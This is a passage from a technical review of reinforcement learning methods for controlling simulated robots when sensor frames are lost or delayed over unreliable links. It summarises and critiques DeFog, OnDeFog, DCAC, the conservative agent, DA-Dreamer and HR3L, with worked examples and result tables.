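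The bound on the average loss also does not account for redundancy. It adds up the downtime of each sensor separately, and Vogt-Lowell and colleagues note that correlations between sensors therefore do not directly affect the expected degradation. This holds for the bound, but correlations can affect how much the machine's performance actually degrades. If two sensors measure the same speed, the policy can manage when either of them fails, but not when both fail together. The bound is the same whether they fail together or separately, as long as each is down for the same share of the time.

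The sensitivities are also a problem for deep networks. A trained network usually has a finite L_π, but it may be very large, and the theorem needs the largest value over all possible inputs. L_Q can be large for any machine that can fall over, because a slightly different push may decide whether the episode continues. When a sensor fails, the availability mask in the policy's input also changes, and the theorem does not account for how that change affects the action.

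The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the policies that did best in the experiments. It covers only policies without memory, whereas the most robust policy in the simulations was a Transformer, a network that takes a series of recent frames as input. The experiments used a single set of failure rates and compared types of network, which the bound does not distinguish, although Vogt-Lowell and colleagues write that the results confirm the insights of the theory.

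A policy with memory could reconstruct part of a missing reading from earlier frames and from the sensors that still work. A bound for such a policy would have to use the reconstruction error instead of the size of the missing reading. That error can be calculated exactly for a linear system with a Kalman filter, but it has to be measured for a trained Transformer on a walking robot.

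## Simulation experiments in which whole frames are lost

Hu and colleagues measured the return of a Transformer that controlled simulated walking robots while up to 90% of its frames were lost. Their method, DeFog (Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping), learns offline from recorded trials in which every frame arrived. During training, a program hides some of the recorded frames, gives the network the number of steps since the last visible frame, and trains it to reproduce the recorded action.

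### The random dropping process

DeFog's setting combines independent losses with hold-last-value, so the controller's version of the state, ŝ(t), is the last state that arrived. Its version of the total reward so far, R(t), follows the same rule, with d again 1 for a dropped frame and 0 for one that arrives:

R̂(t) = d · R̂(t−1) + (1 − d) · R(t)

Most policies have no use for the reward once training is over, but the Decision Transformer needs it at every step.

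### The Decision Transformer

Most reinforcement learning methods estimate the return each action will lead to and prefer actions with high estimates. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, instead predicts which action the recorded controller took next, given the recent past and the reward still to come.

For each time step, the network receives a state, an action and the *return-to-go*, which is the reward still to come before the episode ends. In a recording, a program can calculate this by adding up the later rewards. On a running machine nobody knows the later rewards, so the user sets a target return and the software subtracts what the machine has earned so far:

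ĝ(t) = R_target − R̂(t).

Setting a target return lets researchers train one network on both good and bad episodes and still direct it to produce good ones. Hu and colleagues set high targets. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they set a target of 12,000 even when the best episode in the training data had earned only 5,309.

The network trains on recorded stretches of 20 steps for the robots and 30 for video games. It converts each state, action and return-to-go into a *token*, a vector of fixed length. For the robots, it outputs a probability distribution over the next action, and training raises the probability of the recorded action. The method therefore learns by imitating recorded behaviour, without trial and error.

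### Masking the recordings

DeFog's training program draws a *drop mask*, which marks every frame in the dataset as kept or dropped. It usually drops each frame independently with a fixed probability, but always keeps the first frame of an episode. The program then replaces the state and return-to-go of each dropped frame with those of the last kept frame before it, and leaves the recorded actions unchanged. It draws a new mask every 100 training steps for the robots and every 1,000 for the games, so a frame dropped under one mask will usually be kept under another.

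The network also receives the drop span k. A small encoder, written ψ, turns k into a vector, and the network adds this vector to the state and return-to-go tokens. With φ for the encoders of the three inputs and ω for an encoder of the step number, the tokens are

u_s(t) = φ_s(ŝ(t)) + ψ(k) + ω(t)

u_g(t) = φ_g(ĝ(t)) + ψ(k) + ω(t)

u_a(t) = φ_a(a(t)) + ω(t).

The action token has no drop span because Hu and colleagues assume that the controller always knows its own actions.

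For example, suppose the joint turns from 10 to 18 degrees in five steps, the whole recorded episode earned a return of 20, and the mask drops the frames at steps 3 and 4.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True angle | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Angle in the network's input | 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| True return-to-go | 20 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Return-to-go in the network's input | 20 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 8 |
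| Drop span | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

At step 4, the state token is φ_s(12) + ψ(2) + ω(4) and the return-to-go token is φ_g(17) + ψ(2) + ω(4). The target action came from a controller that had access to the current angle, 16 degrees. To predict that action correctly, the network has to infer, at least implicitly, how two actions have moved a joint that was at 12 degrees two steps ago. Its input contains those two actions, so it has the whole augmented state.

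This stops being true in long gaps. If the network's input covers the last 20 steps in use, as it does in training, a gap of 20 steps or more leaves some of the needed actions out of the input. At a drop rate of 90%, this affects about 12% of all steps.

### Fine-tuning with a frozen trunk

After 100,000 training steps on the robot data, DeFog trains for another 20,000 steps that update only the drop-span encoder and the final part of the network, which turns the Transformer's output into an action. Hu and colleagues describe the drop rate in this stage as typically higher than in the main stage. Yet in their listed settings for the nine robot datasets, the rate rises only for Hopper-Medium, from 50% to 80%, and stays the same for the other eight.

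### How the tests worked

The robots come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah is a flat animal with a front leg and a back leg. Each robot has three public datasets. The expert data come from a fully trained controller and the medium data from one about half as good. The medium-replay data are the trials the medium controller produced during training, so they are more varied but have lower average rewards. The expert and medium sets contain about a million steps each, and the medium-replay sets contain between 200,000 and 400,000.

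Hu and colleagues also used three Atari games, Qbert, Breakout and Seaquest, in which the state is a screen image. For these games, they trained on 500,000 steps, which was 1% of another learner's recorded experience.

The experiments used three random seeds for training, tested drop rates from 0 to 90% and averaged the return over 10 trials. The comparison included the ordinary Decision Transformer, several other offline methods and TD3, a standard online method that trained without lost frames. The robot experiments also included a method by Bouteiller and co-workers that trains online with randomly delayed readings.

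### Results on the robots and games

On Walker2d-Expert, DeFog's return barely fell at drop rates up to 80%. Two standard controllers, the ordinary Decision Transformer and TD3, collapsed at about 67%, but that number is not a sharp threshold. According to the notes to the code, *DeFog* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), a controller that repeats its last action when a frame is missing collapses at 50%. TD3 in effect does the same, because a policy without memory produces the same action when it receives the same reading again.

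With complete frames, DeFog did as well as the ordinary Decision Transformer, although it had trained with 50 to 90% of the frames hidden. This is a little surprising, since a controller that reacts cautiously to stale readings might do the same with fresh ones. The drop span presumably lets the network tell them apart.

HalfCheetah-Expert is the exception to DeFog's good results. DeFog clearly beat the delay-trained rival at drop rates below 50%, but the rival was better at higher rates. Hu and colleagues suggest that the expert recordings cover too narrow a range of situations, whereas the rival could collect its own experience. This makes sense if lost frames push the robot into states that a good controller with complete frames never reaches. There may also be a simpler reason. DeFog trained at a drop rate of only 50% on this dataset, and the rival overtook it at roughly the point where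 the tests became harder than the training. On the medium and medium-replay data, the two methods were about equal overall. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the rival, which assumes a maximum delay and had to treat every longer gap as if it were that long.

In the Atari games, DeFog beat the ordinary Decision Transformer and two other offline methods. In some games it also beat the Decision Transformer with no frames missing. Hu and colleagues believe that hiding frames forces the network to learn how the game behaves. With so little training data, hiding frames may just reduce overfitting, as random masking often does.

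In one demonstration of the method, the HalfCheetah robot continued to act correctly on a frame that was eight steps old, at a drop rate of 90%. In another, it received only the first frame and ran smoothly for more than 24 frames.

These results are impressive, but the simulated robots are the easiest kind of machine to predict. The MuJoCo tasks randomize the starting pose and add no disturbances after that. Chen and colleagues' bound implies that a perfect predictor would lose no return on such a deterministic machine, even if every frame after the first were dropped. The experiments test how well a network learns to predict this kind of machine, but not what happens when wind or uneven ground moves the robot during a gap. No amount of training can recover the missing information about those disturbances.

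### Masked data with a different learner

Hu and colleagues tested whether masked data alone would be enough by running an *ablation*, a repeat of an experiment with one part of the method removed or replaced. They trained TD3+BC, an offline method without a Transformer, on recordings with 50% of the frames hidden. On Hopper and Walker2d, it handled high drop rates slightly better than TD3+BC trained on complete recordings, but on HalfCheetah its performance collapsed. It performed far worse than DeFog in all three environments.

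So masking alone is not enough, but this doesn't show that DeFog needs a Transformer. TD3+BC learns differently from DeFog, and its policy has no memory of past actions, so it can only learn which action is best on average for a reading that may be old. A more informative comparison would use a simpler network that received the last state to arrive, the actions taken since then and the drop span.

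### What to put in place of a missing frame

DeFog repeats the last frame. Hu and colleagues also tried adding random noise to that frame, replacing it with zeros, and replacing it with a placeholder vector that the network learns during training. They scaled the noise to the typical change between consecutive frames and let it accumulate over a gap, to imitate the drift of the unknown true state.

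| Filler | Result |
|---|---|
| Last frame (DeFog) | Best overall |
| Last frame plus noise | No improvement, and worse with more noise |
| Zeros | Not much better than the ordinary Decision Transformer |
| Learned placeholder | Better than the ordinary Decision Transformer, but worse than zeros |

Noise fails because it makes the last reading less accurate without indicating which way the machine has moved.

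The poor result for zeros is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues argue that a zero carries no information, but the Transformer's input also includes earlier frames. These include the last real frame unless the gap is longer than the network's window, so repeating that frame usually adds no information. Repetition probably makes learning easier because it puts the old reading and its age in the same position, the one from which the network predicts the action. If so, the ranking of fillers is specific to this kind of network. A policy without memory loses the last reading altogether if the software fills the gap with zeros.

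### The drop span

Without any drop-span information, DeFog's performance fell. Removing the step number instead did little harm.

Hu and colleagues also tested a less direct way of giving the network the same information, in which they labelled each repeated frame with the step at which it had originally arrived. In the example above, the state token at step 4 would carry ω(2) instead of ψ(2) + ω(4), and the network could find the drop span by subtracting 2 from 4. This was much worse than the explicit drop span on four of the nine robot datasets and slightly worse on the other five. The details of this test are somewhat unclear, since they also write that they leave out the step number for the MuJoCo robots.

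Yotsufuji and colleagues, who built an online version of DeFog, found a similar pattern when they removed the drop span. At drop rates around 50%, removing it sharply reduced the return on Hopper-Medium and HalfCheetah-Medium but made little difference on both Walker2d datasets and on Hopper's replay data. A network can partly make up for the missing drop span by counting repeated frames, because these are identical to the last digit, which almost never happens with fresh readings from a moving robot. Networks seem to learn to do this on some datasets and not on others.

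### Masks that never change

In another test, the program drew one mask at the start and kept it, so 50% to 90% of the recorded frames were never used in training. The return was about the same as with changing masks on most datasets, but it fell on the replay data for HalfCheetah and Hopper, which are already small. At the listed drop rate of 80%, about 40,000 of HalfCheetah's 202,000 replay frames would remain.

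This suggests that recordings with many missing frames can still be useful for training. But the recorded actions were complete and came from controllers that had received every frame. A log from a real link with losses would contain the actions of a controller working from old readings, and those actions would be less useful to imitate.

### Predicting the state and hiding the actions

Theory suggests that a controller with missing readings should estimate the machine's current state, so Hu and colleagues trained the network to output the true state as well as the action. To their surprise, the return fell significantly on four of the nine robot datasets. The drop mostly disappeared when the network also had to predict the return-to-go. They suspect that the training signals were imbalanced, in which case the drop would reflect a problem with the training procedure and would not be evidence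 against state estimation.

Hiding the recorded actions together with the frames also reduced the return. This is what the theory of the augmented state predicts.

### Does fine-tuning help?

On all nine robot datasets, the fine-tuned network did at least as well as the one without fine-tuning. The gains were largest at high drop rates, for example on Hopper-Medium and Walker2d-Expert. Fine-tuning only the drop-span encoder or only the action predictor gave mixed results, and neither was clearly better than fine-tuning both.

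The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the trunk, because the fine-tuned network trained for 20% more steps and Hopper-Medium was also the dataset with a higher drop rate in the second stage. Yotsufuji and colleagues made a fairer comparison in their online version by keeping the total number of training steps the same with and without freezing. The difference was small, and they left the frozen stage out of their method.

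### Bursts in training

Hu and colleagues also replaced the independent masks with bursts from a two-state Markov chain. The next frame had a 90% chance of being dropped after a dropped frame and a 20% or 30% chance after a kept one, which gave overall drop rates of 67% and 75%. The resulting networks performed much like one that had trained with independent losses at 90%. With the chance of a burst continuing held fixed, the return was generally higher when new bursts started less often.

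These results follow almost directly from the loss probabilities in the masks. When a frame is missing, the probability that it is exactly the kth in a row to be lost is 0.9 to the power k − 1, times 0.1, whether losses are independent at 90% or come in these bursts. The network therefore trains on the same mixture of short and long gaps in both cases. The only difference is that complete frames make up a third or a quarter of the total with the burst masks, instead of a tenth.

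This experiment appears to have changed the training but not the tests. Hu and colleagues describe the agents as trained under the Markov process, and they plot the return against the test drop rate alone, which is enough to specify independent losses but not bursts. The experiment therefore isn't evidence that DeFog can handle a bursty link. There is some reason to think it could, because training with independent losses at 90% already includes gaps that average ten steps, compared with two steps at 50%.

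### OnDeFog

An offline learner can only imitate what is in its recordings. Yotsufuji and colleagues tried to overcome this limit with OnDeFog, which adds DeFog's masks and drop span to the Online Decision Transformer, a version of the Decision Transformer that keeps learning from its own trials.

OnDeFog first trains offline for 5,000 steps on masked recordings and fills a store with up to 1,000 of the best recorded episodes. It then repeats the following cycle 1,500 times:

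1. The current policy controls the robot for one episode, with a target of twice the best achievable return to encourage exploration.
2. The program replaces this target with the return that the robot actually earned, so that the network learns which actions lead to which return.
3. The new episode takes the place of the oldest one in the store.
4. The network trains for 300 steps on episodes from the store, with frames hidden at random.

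For simplicity, Yotsufuji and colleagues assume that no frames are lost while the policy controls the robot in these trials, and the program simulates the losses afterwards by applying masks. Someone whose only connection to the robot loses frames could use the method in this form only if the robot kept its own complete log. The assumption also removes much of the benefit of learning online, because the policy is much less likely to reach the awkward states that lost frames cause and so has less chance to learn to recover from them.

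The tests used the medium and medium-replay datasets for the same three robots, with five random seeds and 100 evaluations per method. As the drop rate rose, OnDeFog's return fell more gradually than that of the Online Decision Transformer, which fell sharply. At low drop rates, OnDeFog performed equally well or slightly worse, probably because it had trained with 80% of the frames hidden (50% on Hopper-Medium).

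OnDeFog did as well as DeFog or better on the replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, where many recorded episodes are poor and the robot's own trials can improve on them. It did worse on the replay data for HalfCheetah. On the medium data, it did slightly worse for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but not for Hopper. Yotsufuji and colleagues think that its exploration found nothing better than the medium recordings and that the quality of the stored episodes declined. Such a decline is likely because each cycle removes an old episode, however good, and none of the original recordings are left after 1,000 of the 1,500 cycles.

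One proposed explanation for the HalfCheetah results is that a larger space of possible actions makes exploration harder. This can't be the whole explanation, because HalfCheetah and Walker2d both have six motors, yet OnDeFog did well on Walker2d's replay data.

The results are averages over the middle half of the episodes. This makes the curves less sensitive to a few unusual runs, but it also discards the worst quarter of episodes. If a robot fell only after rare long gaps, the falls would barely affect the averages.

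### What the experiments leave out

Both methods depend on every command reaching the machine. If the link loses some, the action history in the network's input is wrong. The test with hidden actions suggests that this would matter, but only indirectly, because a missing action is less misleading than a wrong one.

Both methods also need to know when a frame is missing. If a driver in the joint example repeats the old angle without reporting the loss, the network receives 12 degrees with a drop span of 0 at step 4. In training, that input always meant that the current angle was 12 degrees. A network that has learned to rely on the drop span could well do worse here than one trained without it.

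Another weakness is that Hu and colleagues set the training drop rate separately for each dataset, at 50%, 80% or 90% for the robots. For Qbert they used 40%, and for the other two games they raised the rate from 0 to 80% during training. Someone with a new machine would also have to choose a rate, and if the only way to choose well is to try several policies on the machine with frames missing, the method is no longer fully offline. The best rate may also depend more on the data than on the link, since on Hopper it was 90% for the expert data and 50% for the medium data in the same tests.

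### Later comparisons

Few recent papers apart from OnDeFog seem to test against DeFog. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) did so in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, but for a different problem, errors in the training data. They altered 30% of the recorded states, actions or rewards with random noise and, for most tasks, kept only 10% or 1% of the recordings. On a scale where expert performance is about 100, DeFog averaged 38.1, the ordinary Decision Transformer 45.1 and their method 57.8.

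DeFog's disadvantage was largest with noisy states, where it scored 33.9 against the Decision Transformer's 46.0. With noisy actions the two were equal. Xu and colleagues explain that hiding whole frames works if the rest of the recording contains the same information, and that damaged recordings have less of this redundancy. The result is consistent with DeFog's weaker performance on small datasets when the masks never changed. These tests did not include frames lost while the robot was running.

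*Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later work on offline training, but it does not build on DeFog. It also uses complete recordings to prepare a policy for a worse link, but one that delays readings instead of losing them. Zhan and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work that learns delay-robust policies offline from delay-free data alone, though DeFog had done something very similar for lost frames two years earlier. A direct comparison would be useful because Zhan and colleagues train a Transformer to predict the machine's present state and build the policy on that prediction, whereas predicting the state made DeFog worse on several datasets.

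*Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* also reports results for missing frames, again without a comparison with DeFog. On ten difficult simulated tasks, a robot arm that planned the whole task in advance and revised its plan at new observations succeeded 56% of the time with all observations and 53% with some withheld at random. A version that planned a short way ahead and stood still whenever an observation was missing fell from about 49% to 21%. A controller that planned everything from the first observation and ignored all later ones did better than that, at 34%. In five other tasks, where objects moved and no observations were missing, the same controller succeeded only 10% of the time.

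## Simulation experiments with late readings and unreliable links

When readings are late instead of lost, the controller must decide how long to wait for them and what to do with any that arrive after newer ones.

A learning method that does not account for delay can fail even when the delay is a single step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020) used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard online method, to train a controller for a simulated robot whose commands took effect one step late. The resulting policy did little better than random actions. Its input contained only the latest reading, not the command already on its way. When the input included that command, the same method learned the task.

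### The action buffer

Ramstedt and colleagues developed DCAC (Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic) from SAC. It is the delay-trained method that outperformed DeFog on HalfCheetah's expert data at high drop rates. Its input consists of the newest reading, the last K actions, the observation delay, and the action delay, which is the number of steps a command takes to have an effect. K is the longest total delay the designer allows for. This input is the augmented state with a fixed length, and it makes the network's behaviour part of the process that the policy learns to control. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) recommends the same approach for varying delays and packet loss.

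DCAC also changes how the learner uses old data. An online learner stores its experience and trains on it many times, but the stored action buffers come from older policies. Adding up the rewards of several stored steps would therefore estimate the value of a policy the learner no longer follows.

Delay offers a way round this. If the total delay is three steps, a new action cannot affect any reading or reward that arrives before then. The program can therefore replace such actions in the stored buffers with those the current policy would choose, and the stored readings and rewards remain valid. With ω for the observation delay and α for the action delay, it can use stored steps t = 1, 2, 3 and so on for as long as

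ω(t) + α(t) ≥ t.

In the paper's example, a robot moves along a line. The old policy always goes left and the current one always goes right. The delays allow two steps from the stored starting point. The program changes the latest action in the first buffer and the latest two in the second from "left" to "right", but leaves the recorded positions unchanged. The learner can then add up two real rewards before relying on its own estimate of the rest.

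Using n real rewards multiplies the bias of the estimate by γⁿ. With γ = 0.99 and five steps, the factor is 0.95, so the bias falls by only about 5%. The larger benefit is probably that each update carries information about rewards back over several steps instead of one.

For a realistic test, Ramstedt and colleagues measured the delays on a WiFi link between a computer and a flying robot, then replayed them in the MuJoCo simulator with steps of 20 milliseconds. DCAC clearly beat SAC, although both had the same buffer. On HalfCheetah, only DCAC escaped a poor local solution. No method learned to control Ant, a four-legged robot.

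### The limit of a fixed maximum delay

The designer has to choose K before training. Some WiFi delays were as long as one second, or 50 steps, but readings that took more than 80 milliseconds were nearly always out of date on arrival because a newer one had already arrived. Ramstedt and colleagues could therefore cut off the long delays without visible harm.

A lost reading has an infinite delay, so no buffer is long enough to cover it. The paper recommends discarding readings older than K and writing a special procedure for the "unlikely" case of more than K such readings in a row, but this case can be common on a lossy link. If commands act immediately and losses are independent, a buffer of five actions is too short whenever the last six frames have dropped, which happens on 1.6% of steps at a drop rate of 50% and on 53% of steps at a drop rate of 90%.

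A larger K makes the function harder to learn. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested DCAC on five simulated robots and an inverted pendulum. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is SAC without delay, DCAC averaged 0.63 with delays of up to 5 steps, 0.26 with up to 10 and 0.03 with up to 20.

### Waiting for the slowest reading

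The *conservative agent* from Lee and colleagues makes every reading equally late. The software holds each reading in a queue until it is as old as the longest possible delay, then passes it to the policy together with all actions taken since. Readings that arrived together or in the wrong order leave the queue one at a time, in the right order. Because the delay is now constant, any learning method for constant delays works without changes. At the start of an episode, the robot has to act at random or do nothing until the first reading leaves the queue.

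Lee and colleagues combined the queue with an existing method for constant delays, belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL). In BPQL, only the policy uses the old reading and the list of actions. The *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward during training, uses the machine's true state at each step, because the reading of that state has arrived by the time the program trains. This keeps the critic's input from growing with the delay.

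The table gives average scores on the same scale, with delays drawn uniformly from 1 step to the maximum. Delayed-SAC learns a one-step model of the machine and applies it repeatedly to predict the current state.

| Longest delay | Conservative agent with BPQL | DCAC | Delayed-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 10 steps | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 20 steps | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

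The conservative agent was not the best on every task, although the paper describes it that way. With delays of up to 20 steps, Delayed-SAC kept the inverted pendulum near its full return (934), while the conservative agent reached 567. The pendulum has four state variables and one motor, so a one-step model of it is easy to learn.

Lee and colleagues also ran BPQL by itself with a constant delay equal to the longest one. The returns were close to those of the conservative agent, for example 2,079 and 1,977 on Ant at 20 steps. They have to be close because the policy gets the same inputs in both cases. The good scores in the table therefore reflect how well BPQL copes with a constant delay.

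### What the waiting costs

The conservative agent ignores newer readings that it already has. If delays are uniform between 1 and 20 steps, the newest reading to arrive is on average 5.3 steps old, but the conservative agent acts on one that is 20 steps old. For the a = 1.2 machine with a perfect sensor and a disturbance variance of 1, the best estimate has a mean squared error of about 24 using the newest reading and about 3,300 using the 20-step-old reading.

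The MuJoCo tests hide this drawback of waiting, partly because nothing disturbs the simulated robots while a reading waits. The task's rules also hide it. Lee and colleagues require a controller to use the readings in order and move forward by at most one reading per step, so it can fall further behind but never catch up. After the first reading that takes the full 20 steps, every controller that follows this rule is 20 steps behind until the episode ends, so waiting puts it at almost no further disadvantage. DCAC is designed to skip ahead to the newest reading, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it could do so here.

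Waiting for the slowest reading does the most harm on links with rare long delays. On the WiFi link, a controller that did so would act on information a full second old, and if a frame never arrived, the queue would stop. Lee and colleagues suggest, but do not test, setting a cutoff that few readings exceed and repeating the last reading used whenever a new one arrives too late. This is hold-last-value again, so the delay is no longer constant, and the policy would need the drop span to determine how old its input is.

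### Going back to correct the past

Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) present DA-Dreamer in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*. The method uses each reading as soon as it arrives, even if newer ones have already arrived. It builds on Dreamer-v3, which trains a neural network to predict how the machine behaves (a *world model*) and then trains a policy on experience simulated by that network.

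The world model keeps a summary of the machine's situation and can update it in two ways. It can *predict* the next summary from the previous one and the last action, or it can *correct* that prediction with a reading. At each control step, the program does the following:

1. It sorts the new arrivals by their time stamps.
2. It returns to the last complete point, which is the latest step up to which every reading has arrived.
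3. From there, it works forward to the present, correcting at each step that has a reading and predicting at each step that has none.
4. It passes the result, a belief about the present state, to the policy, which chooses an action.
5. If a late reading has closed the gap, it moves the complete point forward and deletes the readings it no longer needs.

Suppose a sensor reports the angle of a joint but not its speed. The joint normally turns 2 degrees per step, but a knock adds 1 degree between steps 1 and 2. The reading from step 2 arrives at step 4, after the one from step 3, and the reading from step 4 arrives at step 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, the prediction assumes that the joint turns as far as it did in the previous step.

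| Step | True angle | Readings that arrive | Believed angle | Believed last movement | Complete up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 (step 1) | 10 | 2 | Step 1 |
| 2 | 13 | None | 12 | 2 | Step 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 (step 3) | 15 | 3 | Step 1 |
| 4 | 17 | 13 (step 2) | 17 | 2 | Step 3 |
| 5 | 19 | 17 and 19 (steps 4 and 5) | 19 | 2 | Step 5 |

At step 3, the controller estimates that the joint has moved from 12 to 15 degrees since step 2. At 3 degrees per step, it would predict 18 degrees at step 4. When the late reading of 13 degrees for step 2 arrives, the program recalculates from step 1. It now estimates that the joint moved 3 degrees to step 2 and 2 degrees to step 3, so it predicts 17 degrees, which is correct.

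A controller that used only the newest reading would have discarded the 13. That would be harmless if each frame also contained the speed, because the newest frame would then describe the whole state. Readings that arrive out of order therefore matter mainly in partially observable tasks, such as control from camera images.

The method assumes that readings carry time stamps and that each arrives within a maximum delay. If a frame is lost for good, the complete point stops advancing, and the program has to recompute an ever longer stretch unless it stops waiting for that frame after a fixed time. It can then permanently use the prediction in place of the reading, so the method should extend to lost frames fairly easily. Training is a bigger obstacle, since the program trains the world model only after all of an episode's readings have arrived.

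### Results with the world model

Karamzade and colleagues trained each method for a million steps on six MuJoCo tasks, with five random seeds. The table shows results for five of the tasks, with delays drawn uniformly from 0 to 20 steps. Encoding is a method by Wang and co-workers for fully observable tasks. Stack-Dreamer gives the ordinary world model all recent readings and actions as one large input, with zeros for readings that have not arrived.

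| Task | DCAC | Encoding | Stack-Dreamer | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,145 | 4,243 | 1,045 | 2,959 |
| Hopper | 6 | 1,707 | 2,982 | 1,714 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 546 | 418 | 856 |
| HumanoidStandup | 139,807 | 118,457 | 101,241 | 195,611 |
| Swimmer | 34 | 118 | 348 | 350 |

DA-Dreamer clearly lost to Encoding on HalfCheetah and to Stack-Dreamer on Hopper, although the paper claims that it consistently outperforms its rivals. On Reacher, the sixth task, the methods had similar scores. With delays of up to 10 steps, DA-Dreamer also led on HalfCheetah, with 4,985 against 4,189 for Encoding, but it had the lowest average of the four methods on Hopper. Its clearest advantage was on the two humanoid tasks, which have by far the most sensor readings per frame. A general network that receives all the readings together probably has trouble matching each one to its step.

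The next tests changed the distribution of delays after training. All policies trained with delays of 0 to 20 steps and were then tested with delays of 0 to 10, 10 to 20, or close to 10. DA-Dreamer performed much better with shorter delays and only slightly worse with longer ones. Encoding showed the same pattern less strongly. DCAC and Stack-Dreamer hardly benefited from shorter delays, and Stack-Dreamer did much worse with longer ones. These results are useful because designers rarely know the delays in advance. However, no test went beyond the training range of 20 steps, and DCAC's fixed buffer could not have handled longer delays.

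DA-Dreamer can also work without being trained on delays. Karamzade and colleagues trained an ordinary Dreamer policy on perfect readings and added the belief calculation only when running it. With delays of up to 10 steps, its return on HalfCheetah was about half that of the policy trained with delays (2,642 against 4,985), but the two were about equal on Humanoid, and the policy trained without delays did better on HumanoidStandup. *CALF* (2026), a paper on distributed reinforcement learning, describes the robustness gained from training under delays as a consistent finding. The Dreamer results suggest that a good belief calculation can replace some of that training, at least on some machines.

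Because the simulated robots are too predictable, Karamzade and colleagues ran an experiment that added random noise to HalfCheetah's commands, with delays of up to 10 steps. At the lowest noise level, DCAC's return fell from 3,841 to 2,061 and DA-Dreamer's from 4,985 to 3,400, while Encoding's fell least, from 4,189 to 3,539. At the highest level, DA-Dreamer had the best return at 588, compared with 384 for Encoding and 147 for DCAC. Noise makes the task harder even without delay, and the experiment had no undelayed run for comparison, so it is unclear how much of each fall is due to late readings.

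DA-Dreamer was tested on four tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm problems, using camera images and episodes of only 50 steps. It was compared with a controller that treated the newest image as current and one that stood still until a new image arrived. With delays of about 20 steps, the success rates were as follows.

| Task | Newest image as current | DA-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 12% | 91% |
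| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 5% | 45% |
| Reach a point | 25% | 100% |

With delays of up to 5 steps, using the newest image was enough for three of the four tasks. Standing still worked only for closing the drawer, even at these short delays. The drawer task evidently needs no up-to-date information, so it can't be used to tell good methods from bad ones.

### Training both ends of the link

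HR3L (Homomorphic Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning) changes both the controller and what the machine sends, while the methods described so far change only the controller. In *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding*, Talli, Mason and colleagues (2025) place one learner at the machine (the transmitter) and another at the controller (the receiver).

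The transmitter turns each state s into a short list of features φ(s), and each action a into features α(a). It trains these two encoders together with a matrix M and a vector w so that

φ(s′) ≈ M · [φ(s), α(a)]

r ≈ w · [φ(s), α(a)],

where s′ is the next state and r the reward. "Homomorphic" refers to this property: the features form a smaller decision process with the same rewards and corresponding transitions. Details of the state that affect neither future features nor rewards can drop out.

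If a message is lost, the receiver multiplies its last features by M to estimate the current ones. If a message arrives late, the receiver replaces its estimate for the message's time stamp with the features in the message, then applies M once for each step since. DA-Dreamer uses the same idea of prediction and correction, but here the prediction is a single matrix multiplication. The receiver's policy acts on the estimated features.

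When engineers train an encoder and a controller together, they usually send *gradients* from one to the other, which are lists of numbers showing how each output should change to reduce the error. Sending them after every update uses a lot of capacity and requires both ends to stay synchronized. HR3L instead works in rounds of 4,096 steps. During a round, the transmitter sends features and the receiver tries out actions. At the end, the receiver sends back the actions and rewards. The transmitter combines these with its complete record of the states to train the encoders and the model, then sends M and the action encoder to the receiver. The receiver improves its policy from its own record with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard online method.

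HR3L can therefore train over the same poor link it will later use. Unlike OnDeFog, it encounters states caused by lost frames while it is still learning.

### Tests with loss, delay and limited capacity

Talli and colleagues used 25 simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. In the loss tests, the link followed a Gilbert–Elliott model whose bad periods lasted ten steps on average. The link lost 1% of messages in good periods and either 40% or 70% in bad ones, for overall loss rates of about 4.5% and 7.3%.

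HR3L beat a PPO policy that worked on the raw state in 21 tasks. In ten tasks, packet loss reduced PPO's return by more than 30%. HR3L's return fell by less than 5% in nine of these and by about 20% in the tenth. In three other tasks, HR3L failed to learn. Talli and colleagues had not tuned it for individual tasks, and they suggest that more training or a different round length might help.

Some messages still get through during the "bad periods," so runs of consecutive losses average only 1.4 steps on the better link and 2.2 on the worse one. The results don't show how HR3L would perform if a link delivered no messages for ten steps.

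The delay tests used fixed delays of 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds (one to three steps) and varying delays from recordings of an emulated 5G link. For the fixed delays, PPO's input included the actions taken since the last reading. PPO's return was 35% to 45% below the better method's return on a perfect link under fixed delays, and 80% below it under the 5G delays. HR3L's return in the 5G test stayed close to its return on a perfect link.

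Plain PPO is a weak baseline because its policy has no memory of earlier readings. The tests did not include DCAC or any other method built for random delays, so they show that a learned model helps a great deal compared with having none, but not that training both ends is better than adding a model to the controller alone.

The capacity tests used camera images. Sending them raw would take about 17 megabits per second, while sending HR3L's 512 features takes 0.82 megabits per second. If the link can't carry that much, the transmitter sends only the features that the receiver would predict least accurately. To identify them, it needs the receiver's latest action at every step, so in this case the two ends do communicate during a round.

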